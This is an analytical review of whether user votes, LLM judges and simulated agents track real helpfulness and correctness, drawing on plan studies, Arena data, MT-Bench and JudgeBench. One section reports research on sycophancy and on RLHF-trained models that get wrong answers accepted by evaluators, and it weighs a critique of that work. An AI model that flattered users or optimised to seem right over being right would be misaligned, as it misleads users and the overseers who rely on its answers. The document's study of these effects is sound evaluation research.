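The users' figures of 52.0% and 55.7% include half points for ties, so they don't directly give the number of questions on which most users picked the less helpful plan. Balepur and colleagues report elsewhere that they reviewed all 129 such cases, which is enough to work out the rest.

If 129 of the 300 questions were disagreements, then 152 were agreements and 19 were ties. The scores were 52.0% on the 150 maths questions, or 78 points, and 55.7% on the 150 trivia questions, or 83.5 points, for a total of 161.5. That is 9.5 points less than if the other 171 questions had all been agreements, and a tie scores half a point less than an agreement, so 19 of them were ties.

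| Tie rule | Calculation | Users' agreement with measured helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Half a point | 161.5 / 300 | 53.8% |
| Dropped | 152 / 281 | 54.1% |
| Counted as a miss | 152 / 300 | 50.7% |

The calculation assumes that the researchers used the same votes and helpfulness labels for the 129 cases as for the agreement table. It also assumes that only the votes could tie, since measured helpfulness has many decimal places and should almost never tie. The appendix lists slightly different agreement figures without explanation, and those would imply 150 agreements and 21 ties. Either way, users picked the more helpful plan only slightly more often than the less helpful one, and chance alone could produce that margin.

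### Accuracy and speed taken separately

A combined measure of help might hide people's ability to judge one part of it. Balepur and colleagues repeated the analysis with accuracy alone and with time alone. No signal predicted help well under any definition, which they took as confirmation. The maths figures also show a difference that the combined measure hides.

| Agreement with measured helpfulness (maths / trivia, %) | Combined, main table | Combined, appendix | Accuracy alone | Time alone |
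|---|---|---|---|---|
| User preference | 52.0 / 55.7 | 52.7 / 54.3 | 49.7 / 53.0 | 61.3 / 56.3 |
| LLM judge | 58.7 / 56.3 | 59.3 / 55.0 | 61.7 / 55.0 | 54.0 / 58.3 |
| Agent success | 57.3 / 62.7 | 58.7 / 58.0 | 59.3 / 56.0 | 57.3 / 60.7 |

On maths, users' votes matched the faster plan 61% of the time but were no better than chance at picking the more accurate one. The judge's verdicts were better than chance at picking the more accurate plan but not the faster one. People may find it easier to see that a plan is quick than to see where it will lead them into mistakes, and the vote asked about both. With only 150 questions per topic, this result is tentative but worth following up, and the pattern doesn't appear on trivia. Still, it weakens the suggestion that the judge is simply less biased than the users, because the users did better on speed in maths.

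The two combined columns should match, but the agent's figure for trivia differs by nearly five points between them. This makes the main table's highest agreement with measured helpfulness one of its least reliable figures.

### Were users right about themselves?

Because people differ, a majority vote may hide what individuals know about their own needs. If half the users needed short plans, half needed detailed ones, and everyone knew which kind they needed, the majority vote would be little help in judging which plan is better on average, but each person's own vote would still predict how well that person does.

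Balepur and colleagues tested whether users know which plans help them by having them vote between two plans and then giving them one at random. Users generally did no better with the plan they had voted for than with the one they had turned down. Accuracy and solving time were similar, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals. The researchers conclude that learning each user's preferences would not close the gap between what users prefer and what helps them.

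This comparison is stronger evidence than the agreement table. It compares users' votes with their own results, so it doesn't depend on a majority verdict or an estimate of which plan is better overall. The overlapping intervals don't rule out a small benefit, and the paper shows the comparison only in a chart, without giving the sizes of the differences.

### Brevity and familiar words

To find out what attracted votes, Balepur and colleagues measured five features of each plan: number of steps, words per step, word overlap with the question, vocabulary variety and a standard readability score. They then used linear regression to predict votes and results from the differences between the two plans in each pair.

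Users preferred short plans. On maths, each extra step reduced a plan's lead in the share of votes by 12 percentage points, enough to turn an even split into about 44% against 56%. On trivia, the reduction was 8 points. Plans that repeated words from the question did better with users on trivia and with the models on both topics. On maths, plans with a repetitive vocabulary did better with both users and models, perhaps because a list of steps that all begin with "find" looks well organised.

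The five features together accounted for different shares of the variation in each signal:

| Signal | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| User preference | 12% | 14% |
| Preferences of the judge and reward models | 37% | 58% |
| Measured helpfulness | below 0 | 5% |
| Agent success | 0.4% | 3% |

(These are adjusted R² values, which can fall below zero when the features predict nothing, because the adjustment deducts something for each feature used.)

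The researchers describe these features as shallow cues that sway both people and models. This is a fair description of the models, since five crude measurements account for more than half of the variation in their preferences on trivia. The case is weaker for people, because at least 86% of the variation in their votes has some other source, which could include real attempts to think through the plan.

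Users' preference for short plans was justified on trivia, where plans with fewer steps and fewer words per step helped them more. Both effects were statistically significant. On maths, none of the five features predicted which plan would help. Measured helpfulness may also have been hard to predict partly because the measurement was noisy, since results varied with who happened to try each plan.

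### Cases in which most users chose the less helpful plan

Balepur and colleagues read all 129 cases and describe a few recurring patterns. One trivia question was about the country where the Auckland Aces' sport originated. Most users chose a plan with a single search for the country, but when one user tried this, the search tool returned a page about a competition called Super Smash. The other plan split the task into two smaller searches, and everyone who used it got the right answer. Voters could hardly have foreseen how the search tool would behave.

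In another case, the two plans for a question about the film director Andrew Stanton differed in one phrase. One told users to look for his "major films" and the other for his "biggest box office hit". Users preferred the second plan, but only 67% succeeded with it, compared with 100% with the first. Five people typed the phrase from the second plan into the search tool and landed on the page for *John Carter*, which was a box office flop.

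The most lopsided failure was on a pair of maths plans, where every voter chose the one that led to a wrong answer. That plan was neatly laid out, while the correct plan ended with an unnecessary instruction to round the result. The researchers suspect that this redundant step put people off, but the voters also missed the error in the plan they chose. At least one faulty plan therefore got through the manual check.

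The researchers use the basketball problem as an example of familiarity. Most users voted for plan A, which used season totals, although only 30% of attempts with it succeeded and every attempt with plan B did. They point out that advice on averages usually tells students to add everything up before dividing, so plan A would have looked like the normal method.

Plan A's poor results may have a simpler explanation. The calculation printed in the paper is 345 − 60 − 150 = 45, followed by 45 / 15 = 3. The subtraction actually leaves 135 points from three-pointers, which must be divided by three to get 45 baskets. If the plan that users saw also left out that division, anyone who followed it would have computed 135 / 15 and answered 9. The 30% would then reflect a missing step that users overlooked. The paper summarises the plan without reproducing it, so it is unclear whether the users' version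 had the same gap.

The researchers came up with all of these explanations by reading cases after they knew the result. They didn't check whether catchy phrases and familiar methods were just as common in the 152 cases in which users chose well. The patterns are reasonable guesses about why people misjudge plans, and an experiment could test them, for example by changing only the wording of a step.

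### How people failed with the least helpful plans

If unhelpful plans were simply wrong plans, developers could fix the problem by training on correctness. Balepur and colleagues tested this idea on 100 failed attempts, taken from the 25 least helpful plans for users and for the agent on each topic. They sorted each failure into one of five types:

- The plan contained a wrong step. One plan divided the average number of branches by the average height of several trees, although the question asked for the average of the individual ratios.
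- A step was unclear, so that users read two calculations as one.
- The step was right and the person or agent carried it out badly. One user counted six letters in "Jessica" and so got the cost of a letter bracelet wrong.
- The person skipped a step.
- The person made a slip when entering the answer.

Most failures were of the third kind for both people and the agent. The researchers conclude that a correct plan can still be hard to follow, and that a signal of correctness would not detect this.

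The conclusion is plausible, but sorting failures this way is difficult. The paper's example of a slip is a user who submitted 81.78 when the expected answer was 82 and had apparently forgotten to round. But 81.78 also matches another question in the paper, which asks for the average percentage of popcorn kernels that pop in three bags. The three percentages are 80, 84 and 82, which average exactly 82. One of the two plans for that question pools all the kernels instead, which gives 184 / 225, or 81.78%. If the user was following that plan, the fault was in the plan, and it was the same sort of fault as the one with the branches.

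The analysis also covers only failures with the least helpful plans, without comparing them to failures with the better plan for the same question. People miscount letters whatever plan they have, so showing that a plan was unhelpful because it caused such errors would require finding fewer of them with the better plan.

### How far the results reach

The researchers say that the assumption behind preference training, that preferences reflect helpfulness, "completely fails" for the plans they studied. This result is limited evidence about other settings because the plans withhold the answer by design. A chatbot normally gives the answer along with its reasoning, so users may vote for the reply that looks right. A correct answer would also help a person more directly than any plan could. The study tested judgments of guidance, which is harder to check by eye than a finished solution.

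The ten signals don't include correctness labels. All the plans were meant to be correct, so Balepur and colleagues couldn't measure how often users, the judge or the reward models would pick a right answer over a wrong one. They suggest going beyond word problems and trivia to test programming and games, which also have checkable results. They acknowledge that models they didn't test could agree better with measured helpfulness.

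The models in the comparison date from 2024, and much stronger ones now exist. No one seems to have published the same comparison with 2026 models, though some recent studies test parts of it in other settings.

*GAUGE* (2026) comes closest to applying all the signals to the same questions, using transcripts of AI agents handling customer-service tasks. Three people independently rated 150 transcripts for satisfaction, as did two recent models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The models' ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.85 and 0.83, about the same as the 0.85 between one person and another. So current judges can reproduce human opinion very well, at least for this kind of text. But conversations that scored well on satisfaction failed about as often as conversations in general. In one test, the researchers cut a transcript off mid-task, so the customer got nothing. People still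 rated it 4.6 out of 7, higher than any other version the researchers had deliberately made worse.

Judges did better in *GAUGE* when they had the company's policy and assessed whether the agent had resolved the task. Of the conversations that passed this check, 20% had actually failed, compared with 40% of all conversations. In the plan study, GPT-4o had no such reference and had to predict how people would do before they started. A better-informed judge might have come closer to measured helpfulness there too, though predicting who will succeed is harder than checking whether a finished task succeeded.

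LLM judges can also miss errors that only the intended reader would notice. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) studied a tool that writes research summaries tailored to a particular scientist. Interviews and trials with real users revealed nine kinds of error that the study's LLM judges had not detected.

For agent success, the hope in 2025 was to make agents behave more like people, and Balepur and colleagues suggested giving the agent a persona, a description of the person to imitate. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) tried something similar with GPT-5 mini, which played the customer in 50 airline and retail tasks. A new prompt based on findings about real customers made some features of the model's behaviour more human. However, its overall score for resembling people fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the error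 in predicting how well agents do with real customers rose from 0.18 to 0.29. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) also compared agents' success with simulated and real customers and found the simulated ones an unreliable proxy. These models were holding a conversation rather than following a plan with a calculator, so the results don't settle whether a 2026 agent would predict measured helpfulness better than GPT-4o did.

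## Do people prefer the answers that are correct?

People usually prefer the correct answer, but not reliably. When one answer to a maths question on Arena was right and the other wrong, voters chose the right one about three times out of four. Arena has collected similar data on factual questions but does not seem to have published how often voters chose the correct answer, so the evidence on facts is less direct.

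### Arena's fact-checked ranking

By July 2026, Arena had added an optional ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy. Arena's stated reason was that checking facts by hand is slow, so votes may not always reflect errors.

Arena draws a random sample of its battles, as it calls comparisons between two models. Software splits each answer into separate claims and keeps those that someone could check on the web. A statement about the US president's age qualifies, but a statement that he is doing a good job does not. Language models with search tools then estimate the probability that each claim is true, and Arena adjusts the estimates using claims whose truth is already known. If the claims in one answer have an average probability of a and those in the other an average of b, the first answer's share of the win is

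1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)/T)).

Arena set the constant T so that these results vary as much as the votes do. If T were 0.1, an answer averaging 0.95 would get 82% of a win against one averaging 0.80. An answer without checkable claims ties with one whose claims are true and beats one whose claims are false. A model therefore cannot lose a fact check if it makes no checkable claims, and Arena relies on the votes to penalise empty answers.

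Each model then gets the score that best fits both kinds of result, which means minimising

(1 − w) × (misfit to the votes) + w × (misfit to the fact checks),

plus a small term that discourages extreme scores. The weight w is 25% by default. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains that this is enough to keep inaccurate models away from the top while still respecting what people like. The same page calls the fact checks "very pedantic" and argues that most people would rather have an informative answer that is 90% true than a flawless one with very little in it. That is a reasonable view, but it makes the 25% a judgment about what a ranking should reward. It doesn't measure how much accuracy matters to voters.

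Arena has checked more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 battles. In ordinary chat, 87% of the claims were true, and answers averaged five claims each. If errors occurred at random, about half of all five-claim answers would contain at least one. Errors probably cluster in certain answers, which would lower that share, but voters must often have judged answers that contained a mistake.

Arena reports only a weak positive correlation between models' preference and factuality scores. The correlation compares models' average scores, so it can't show how voters chose when one answer was more accurate than the other. If the leading models were about equally accurate and differed mainly in style, the correlation would be weak even if voters rejected every false answer they saw.

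Most of the models that voters rank highest lose points as the weight on factuality rises. Some of this drop would occur with any second measure only loosely related to the first, since the leaders on one would rarely lead on the other. The differences between companies are more informative. OpenAI's GPT models mostly gain or hold steady, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models mostly hold steady or fall. Arena suggests that a long answer full of facts can win votes by looking thorough, even as it introduces errors.

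### Citations that don't support the claim

Voters also seem to take citations on trust. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 votes on answers from models that search the web and cite their sources. They added features of the answers to the formula that Arena uses to rank models, and found that longer answers and answers with more citations were more likely to win.

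For about 800 conversations, a language model compared each cited page with the claim it was attached to. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Other things being equal, a one-unit lead in either kind, on the study's scale, would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

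This suggests that few voters open the links. It doesn't show that they accept false answers, because a claim can be true even if the page cited for it is irrelevant. Miroyan and colleagues stress that their analysis is purely correlational, so models that cite more may write better answers in other ways.

Another part of the study is more favourable to voters. It compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search in ordinary chat, and hid the citations. Over 544 battles, users showed no clear preference overall, but they favoured the version with search when they were looking up a fact. Because they couldn't see citations, they must have been responding to the text itself. They may have recognised the better information, or just liked the more exact names, dates and figures.

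### Choosing a known falsehood

In *Fool Me, Fool Me* (Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria, 2024), crowd workers saw two ChatGPT answers about an event too recent for the model to know. The instructions said that one answer gave false information and that ChatGPT admitted in the other that it might not know, so the workers did not have to detect the falsehood themselves. Eighty people made five choices each, and they chose the false answer 273 times out of 400 (68%).

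After each choice, participants had to mark a sentence from the answer they had picked as true or false, and those who got it wrong had to wait 30 seconds. This probably did little to deter them from choosing the false answer, since the instructions had already warned them about it, and 85% of those who chose it marked the sentence correctly. In the experiment without this follow-up question, participants chose the false answer 247 times out of 355 (70%), although the paper's breakdown by gender reverses the two labels for that experiment.

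Even if each person's five choices had all been the same, leaving only 80 independent data points, the 95% interval would be about 58% to 78%, so the majority is unlikely to be due to chance.

The result is harder to interpret. Neither answer told people what had happened, and the question was only which response they preferred, so some may have judged the quality of the writing. In their feedback, participants rated accuracy as more important than confidence, and some said they trusted ChatGPT more when it admitted ignorance. The experiment doesn't show that people would pick a falsehood over an equally informative true answer. But a reward model trained on these choices would score the invented answer higher, whatever the participants' reasons.

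### How careful are Arena's voters?

Surge AI, a company that sells human annotation, analysed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It blames voters who skim for two seconds and reward length, bold type and emojis. In one of its two examples, the winning answer listed a 9-inch round cake pan as the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, though their areas are about 64 and 117 square inches. In the other, the winning answer had a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene.

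The examples show that voters sometimes choose a wrong answer, but the 52% is hard to interpret. Surge AI doesn't explain how it selected the votes, who reviewed them or how it treated ties. The 48% agreement is close to chance if the reviewers had only two options, but better than chance if they could also choose a tie. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 Arena votes from 2025 in *Who Defines "Best"?* and found that each side won about 36% of the time, with the rest being ties. Two people voting at random in those proportions would agree only 34% of the time.

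Arena's founders had reached the opposite conclusion in 2024. Chiang and colleagues took 160 of GPT-4 Turbo's battles against Llama 2 13B and 160 against GPT-3.5 Turbo. Graduate students at Berkeley judged them without seeing the models' names, spending three to five minutes on each and checking facts with a search engine. Voters agreed with these experts 73% to 83% of the time, which Chiang and colleagues considered high.

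However, GPT-4 Turbo was by far the stronger model and won at least 76% of the time with every group of raters, so chance agreement is high. The last column below shows chance agreement estimated from the published win rates, assuming no ties.

| Opponent of GPT-4 Turbo | Raters | Agreement | Expected from win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | 74.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | Voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73.0% |
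| Llama 2 13B | The two experts | 89.8% | 79.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Voters and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Voters and expert 2 | 83.1% | 70.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | The two experts | 79.4% | 75.6% |

Voters beat the estimate by 5 to 12 points in three of the four comparisons. With 160 battles, each figure has a margin of error of 6 or 7 points. So voters and experts clearly agreed about which model was better, which is what a leaderboard needs. There is much less evidence that voters judged individual answers as the experts did. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between voters and experts to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

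Some votes in later data can also have little to do with quality. Jung and colleagues found more than 1,000 prompts that were only greetings, such as "hi there", and voters named a winner in 79% of them. Miroyan and colleagues compared Search Arena's voters with experts on 100 samples and found 68% agreement with ties excluded. This is better than guessing, but the margin of error is at least 9 points.

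Both sides have a commercial interest, since Surge AI sells an alternative to free votes and Arena depends on them. Neither compared votes with correctness labels, which would show how often voters reward errors.

### Votes on maths answers

Jung and colleagues compared people's preferences with correctness in maths. They started with 8,035 prompts that Arena had tagged as mathematics and used GPT-5.2 to pick out 2,773 with a definite answer. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash then marked both responses to each prompt as right or wrong, and the researchers kept the 2,143 cases on which the two models agreed.

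| Responses | Share of cases | Approximate number | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 67% | 1,440 | Voters named a winner 56% of the time |
| One right, one wrong | 23% | 490 | Voters chose the right one 74% of the time |
| Both wrong | 10% | 210 | Not reported |

The 74% has a margin of error of about 4 points, so voters did far better than chance. They may have done even better, because the paper doesn't say whether the remaining 26% includes ties. But the correctness labels come from language models, and leaving out the 630 cases on which the models disagreed probably removed many hard problems, where voters would be more likely to pick the wrong answer.

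Correctness also decides fewer votes than the 74% figure implies. In this sample, about 360 votes favoured a right answer over a wrong one, while about 800 favoured one of two right answers. Maths votes therefore depend heavily on presentation, even when voters are good at spotting errors.

No single style explains those 800 votes. When both answers were right, GPT-5.2 labelled half of the winners as concise and nearly half as elaborating beyond a minimal answer. In a narrower test using pairs of correct solutions by Gemini 2.0 Flash, *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) reports a strong preference for short solutions over ones in which the model changed course partway through. Votes can therefore penalise a model for visibly correcting itself, even when its answer is right.

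Accuracy still helps a model's ranking in maths. MiniMax-M1 was 19th in Jung and colleagues' overall ranking but first in maths, where it was also the fourth most accurate model.

### Ratings of maths help

Ratings seem to follow correctness more closely than votes do, partly because of how researchers collect them. In *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions*, Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2023) asked people ranging from undergraduates to professors to work on university-level proofs with three OpenAI models (InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4), without telling them which model they were using. Participants rated each response from 0 to 6 for mathematical correctness and, separately, for helpfulness. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.83 over 261 interactions.

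The same person gave both ratings, so the 0.83 relates helpfulness to what people believed was correct. Someone who misses a false step will probably rate the proof highly on both scales. Collins and colleagues found that some participants who had doubted they could solve a problem alone then rated a flawed response as completely correct. They suggest sending the conversations to outside evaluators, which would provide the missing correctness labels.

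The exceptions show why a helpful answer need not be correct. One GPT-4 response scored 2 for correctness but 4 for helpfulness. It was full of errors, but it outlined a valid proof and named the theorem the participant needed. Other responses scored 6 for correctness but 3 for helpfulness, in some cases because they were too wordy. A mathematician can repair a flawed outline, but a student who trusts it may not get far. These ratings don't measure who solved more problems, which users' preferences barely predicted on the maths questions in the plan study by Balepur and colleagues.

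### Does preference training make errors harder to spot?

If people sometimes reward wrong answers, a model trained on their preferences could learn to produce answers that only look right. Early research on this concerned sycophancy, the tendency of a model to match the user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. In existing human preference data, people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models also sometimes chose well-written sycophantic answers over correct ones. However, a later paper by Wen and colleagues points out that in the human test, the researchers had explicitly told the model to deceive people. The test therefore shows that a model can fool people when instructed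 to, but not that its ordinary answers do.

A newer analysis, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), narrows the claim about preference data. It covers three datasets, including Chatbot Arena votes, and accounts for whether what the user said was valid. Preferred responses were only somewhat more validating on average, and the largest differences were often in cases where agreeing with the user was appropriate. A preference for agreement is a problem only when the user is wrong, since agreeing with a user who is right gives the correct answer.

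Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, directly tested the effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of preference training that Lambert describes. In the reading task, a model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or students, then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with access to the passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it.

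The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models, one based on Arena votes and one on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

| Task and training signal | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
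| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training, but evaluators accepted many more of the wrong ones. The reading task was very hard to judge even before training, when evaluators were wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), far more than most people can read in three minutes.

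*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) later found serious problems in that paper's training code. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could only reward arguments that sounded good. The model being trained was given an extract too short to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. It had little chance to learn to answer correctly, so persuasion was the main way to earn a reward. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information by design, but their paper doesn't mention this.

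Chandna and colleagues repeated the training based on Arena votes, but used a newer model, gave it the full passage and had it write out its reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. Most of the improvement disappeared when they cut the passages again but kept the other changes.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, and its finding about people holds however the model came to write its wrong answers. The evaluators had the whole passage, and after the model was trained on Arena votes, they accepted 70% of the wrong answers they saw. Their critique does undermine the claim that normal preference training produces such answers, although Chandna and colleagues agree that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

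### When people catch errors

Evaluators in the programming task were best placed to find mistakes because they could write their own tests and run the code. In a pilot study, they wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and kept them simple, so they tended to miss bugs that a quick check would not reveal. Their verdicts correlated more strongly with whether a program passed the two easiest tests (0.59) than with whether it was correct (0.49).

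The maths votes fit this description. Jung and colleagues found that voters went wrong on complex formulas and on calculations that need precision, such as discounts, taxes and square roots. These topics aren't advanced, but checking an answer means redoing the calculation. Someone who has just asked a chatbot for the answer may not want to do that, even when it would take only a few seconds with a calculator, as in the cake pan example.

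Knowing the subject also helps people spot errors. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who took part in the study by Collins and colleagues, noticed that GPT-4 often gave a wrong example and then justified it with reasoning whose flaws were obvious to a trained mathematician. Less confident participants could not count on seeing those flaws. For facts, a few minutes with a search engine can partly replace expertise, which is how Arena's graduate students found errors that voters had missed.

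People also need a reason to care about the truth of what they choose. In another experiment by Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues, participants chose between a plain ChatGPT answer and a copy that marked which statements were true and which were false. They preferred the plain version 60% of the time, but only 51% when they knew they would have to judge one of its statements afterwards. An ordinary Arena vote has no such follow-up, and voters lose nothing by choosing a wrong answer.

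Votes are therefore a fair guide to correctness when the voter knows the subject or can check the answer in seconds, but a poor one when the error is in a source voters don't open, a calculation they don't repeat or a text too long for them to read. This may get worse as models improve. Both answers were already right in two-thirds of the maths cases from 2025, and as that share grows, fewer votes will depend on correctness.

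## Do LLM judges agree with people, and with the correct answer?

Since at least 2023, LLM judges have agreed with human votes about as often as people agree with each other. They have since become much better at telling a right answer from a wrong one. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both released in February 2026, pick the right answer in more than 90% of pairs on a test where GPT-4o does so in about two-thirds. But all three models agree with human votes at almost the same rate.

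### GPT-4 and human votes in 2023

Much of the confidence in LLM judges comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The paper introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. Six models, from GPT-4 to the much weaker LLaMA-13B, answered the questions. Then 58 people, most of them graduate students, compared the answers in pairs. GPT-4 also compared each pair, once in each order, and the result counted as a tie if its choice reversed.

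| Agreement on answers to the first part | Ties kept as a third verdict | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| Guessing | 33% | 50% |

Zheng and colleagues concluded that a strong judge could stand in for human voters. Their 85% agreement rate became the best-known figure, but it covers only the pairs on which GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict and the person had a preference. Agreement also depended on the models being compared. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when two models were closely matched and nearly always when one was far stronger.

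A judge that shares the majority's taste can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, even if its judgment is no better than theirs. If 90% of people prefer answer A, two people chosen at random will agree 82% of the time, but a judge that picks A will agree with a randomly chosen person 90% of the time.

When a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed that person GPT-4's verdict and asked whether it was reasonable. People said yes in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The verdicts may have pointed out something people had missed, or they may only have been well argued.

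Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders. In 14 of the 20 comparisons, it accepted a wrong answer as correct. One question asked for the total cost of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which is $280. The two answers were $115 and $295. GPT-4 chose $295, and its explanation added 100, 90 and 90 to get 295. When given the question alone, it answered 280.

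GPT-4 could therefore solve this problem, but failed to once it had seen a wrong solution. Telling it to work out its own answer before judging cut the failures from 14 to 6, although it sometimes copied a mistake from the answers it was judging. Having GPT-4 solve each problem in a separate conversation, then pasting that solution into the judging prompt, cut the failures to 3. The test used only ten questions, but the drop from 14 to 3 is large. The headline agreement figure was unlikely to reveal this weakness because only an eighth of MT-Bench is maths.

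### Pairs with one right answer

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) took the labels in *JudgeBench* from answer keys rather than human votes, which can't show when the voters are wrong. They started with difficult questions from college-level exams, logic puzzles, maths competitions and programming contests. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and software marked the answers. If GPT-4o was always right or always wrong on a question, the researchers dropped it. Otherwise they paired a right answer with a wrong one.

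A second model, GPT-4o mini, checked that the "wrong" answers were not right answers in an unexpected format. The final set has 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on maths and 42 on coding.

The same model wrote both answers, so their style is similar and a judge gains little by rewarding good presentation. The judge also can't favour its own answer over another model's. But the set consists of questions that GPT-4o answers inconsistently, which makes it unusually hard for GPT-4o as a judge.

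Tan and colleagues showed each pair to the judge in both orders and counted the pair as wrong if the judge's choice changed. GPT-4o scored 51% with a simple prompt and 57% with a prompt that made it write its own answer first. A judge that flipped a coin for each order would pick the right answer both times in only 25% of pairs, so 51% is better than random guessing, although Tan and colleagues describe it as no better.

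The same rule explains why later studies report higher scores for the same models. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, GPT-4o mini saw each JudgeBench pair once and was right 67.6% of the time. In a separate test, it changed its verdict on 38% of pairs when the order of the answers changed. It is right in exactly one of the two orders on such pairs, so they contribute about 19 points to the 67.6%. That leaves about 49% of pairs on which it would be right in both orders, close to the 50% that Tan and colleagues measured.

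Models that reason at length before answering did much better even in the original study. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 71% at its lowest reasoning setting and 81% at its highest, compared with 57% for GPT-4o with the same prompt.

### Twenty-one judges on two tests

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges on both MT-Bench and JudgeBench, so each judge's agreement with people can be compared with its agreement with the answer key. The table shows eight of the judges.

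| Judge | Released | Human votes (MT-Bench) | Correct answer (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 83.0% | 75.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 84.3% | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 84.9% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.6% | 81.2% |
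| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | 78.8% | 69.6% |

All 21 judges agree with human votes between 79% and 85% of the time, and 17 of them are within three points of each other. Their agreement with the correct answer varies more, from 65% to 96%. Ranked by kappa, Llama 3.3 70B is fifth on MT-Bench, which uses human votes, and twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests correctness. A developer who chose it for its agreement with people would therefore get one of the worst judges of correctness in the study.

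The judges' responses to swapping the order of the answers fit this picture. Llama 3.3 70B reversed 8% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 25% on JudgeBench, while Claude Opus 4.6 reversed 4% on MT-Bench and 2% on JudgeBench. A judge that can work out the correct answer has a reason to choose it in either order. Otherwise, it may choose based on position.

These scores may understate what the newer models can do, since the researchers turned off their built-in reasoning or kept it to a minimum. They may also overstate it, because JudgeBench has been public since 2024 and draws on public exams, so newer models may have seen some of the questions and answers in training. The benchmark's difficulty also depends on GPT-4o's right and wrong answers, and pairs made from a 2026 model's answers would probably be much harder to judge.

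### Why agreement with people stopped rising

Disagreement among voters limits how often a judge can match them. Two people agreed on 81% of first-part pairs when neither called a tie. If people split in the same proportion on every pair, about 89% would be in the majority each time, and a judge that always sided with the majority would match a given voter 89% of the time. If people were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the same judge would match a given voter only 81% of the time. The true ceiling lies between these figures. GPT-4o, at 83%, was already within this range, so better models had little left to gain.

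MT-Bench is also a limited test of a judge's problem-solving ability, because only 30 of its 80 questions are about maths, reasoning or coding. The others include requests such as writing a travel blog post about Hawaii, where a judge needs to share the voters' taste to agree with them.

Scoring a judge by its agreement with voters penalises it for catching errors they missed. Jung and colleagues found that when one maths answer was right and the other wrong, Arena's voters chose the right one 74% of the time. On those pairs, a judge that was always right would match the voters only 74% of the time, and one that made the same mistakes as the voters could match them more often. Unless someone also checks the answers, we can't tell whether a judge that disagrees with people is wrong.

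The preference for longer answers, which people and early LLM judges shared, seems to have faded. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by adding a reworded copy of a list each already contained. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 9% of the time. Norman and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.01 or less between length and verdict for all 21 judges. Their measure may be missing something, because a fair judge should favour longer answers to some extent if stronger models tend to write them.

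The 85% agreement on MT-Bench doesn't carry over to other material. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) compared models with people on 20 datasets and found that agreement varied widely with the task and the human raters' expertise, although models did well at assessing mathematical reasoning. In the plan study by Balepur and colleagues, GPT-4o matched users on only 67% to 69% of questions, with ties counted as half a match.

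### Does raw agreement overstate by 33 to 41 points?

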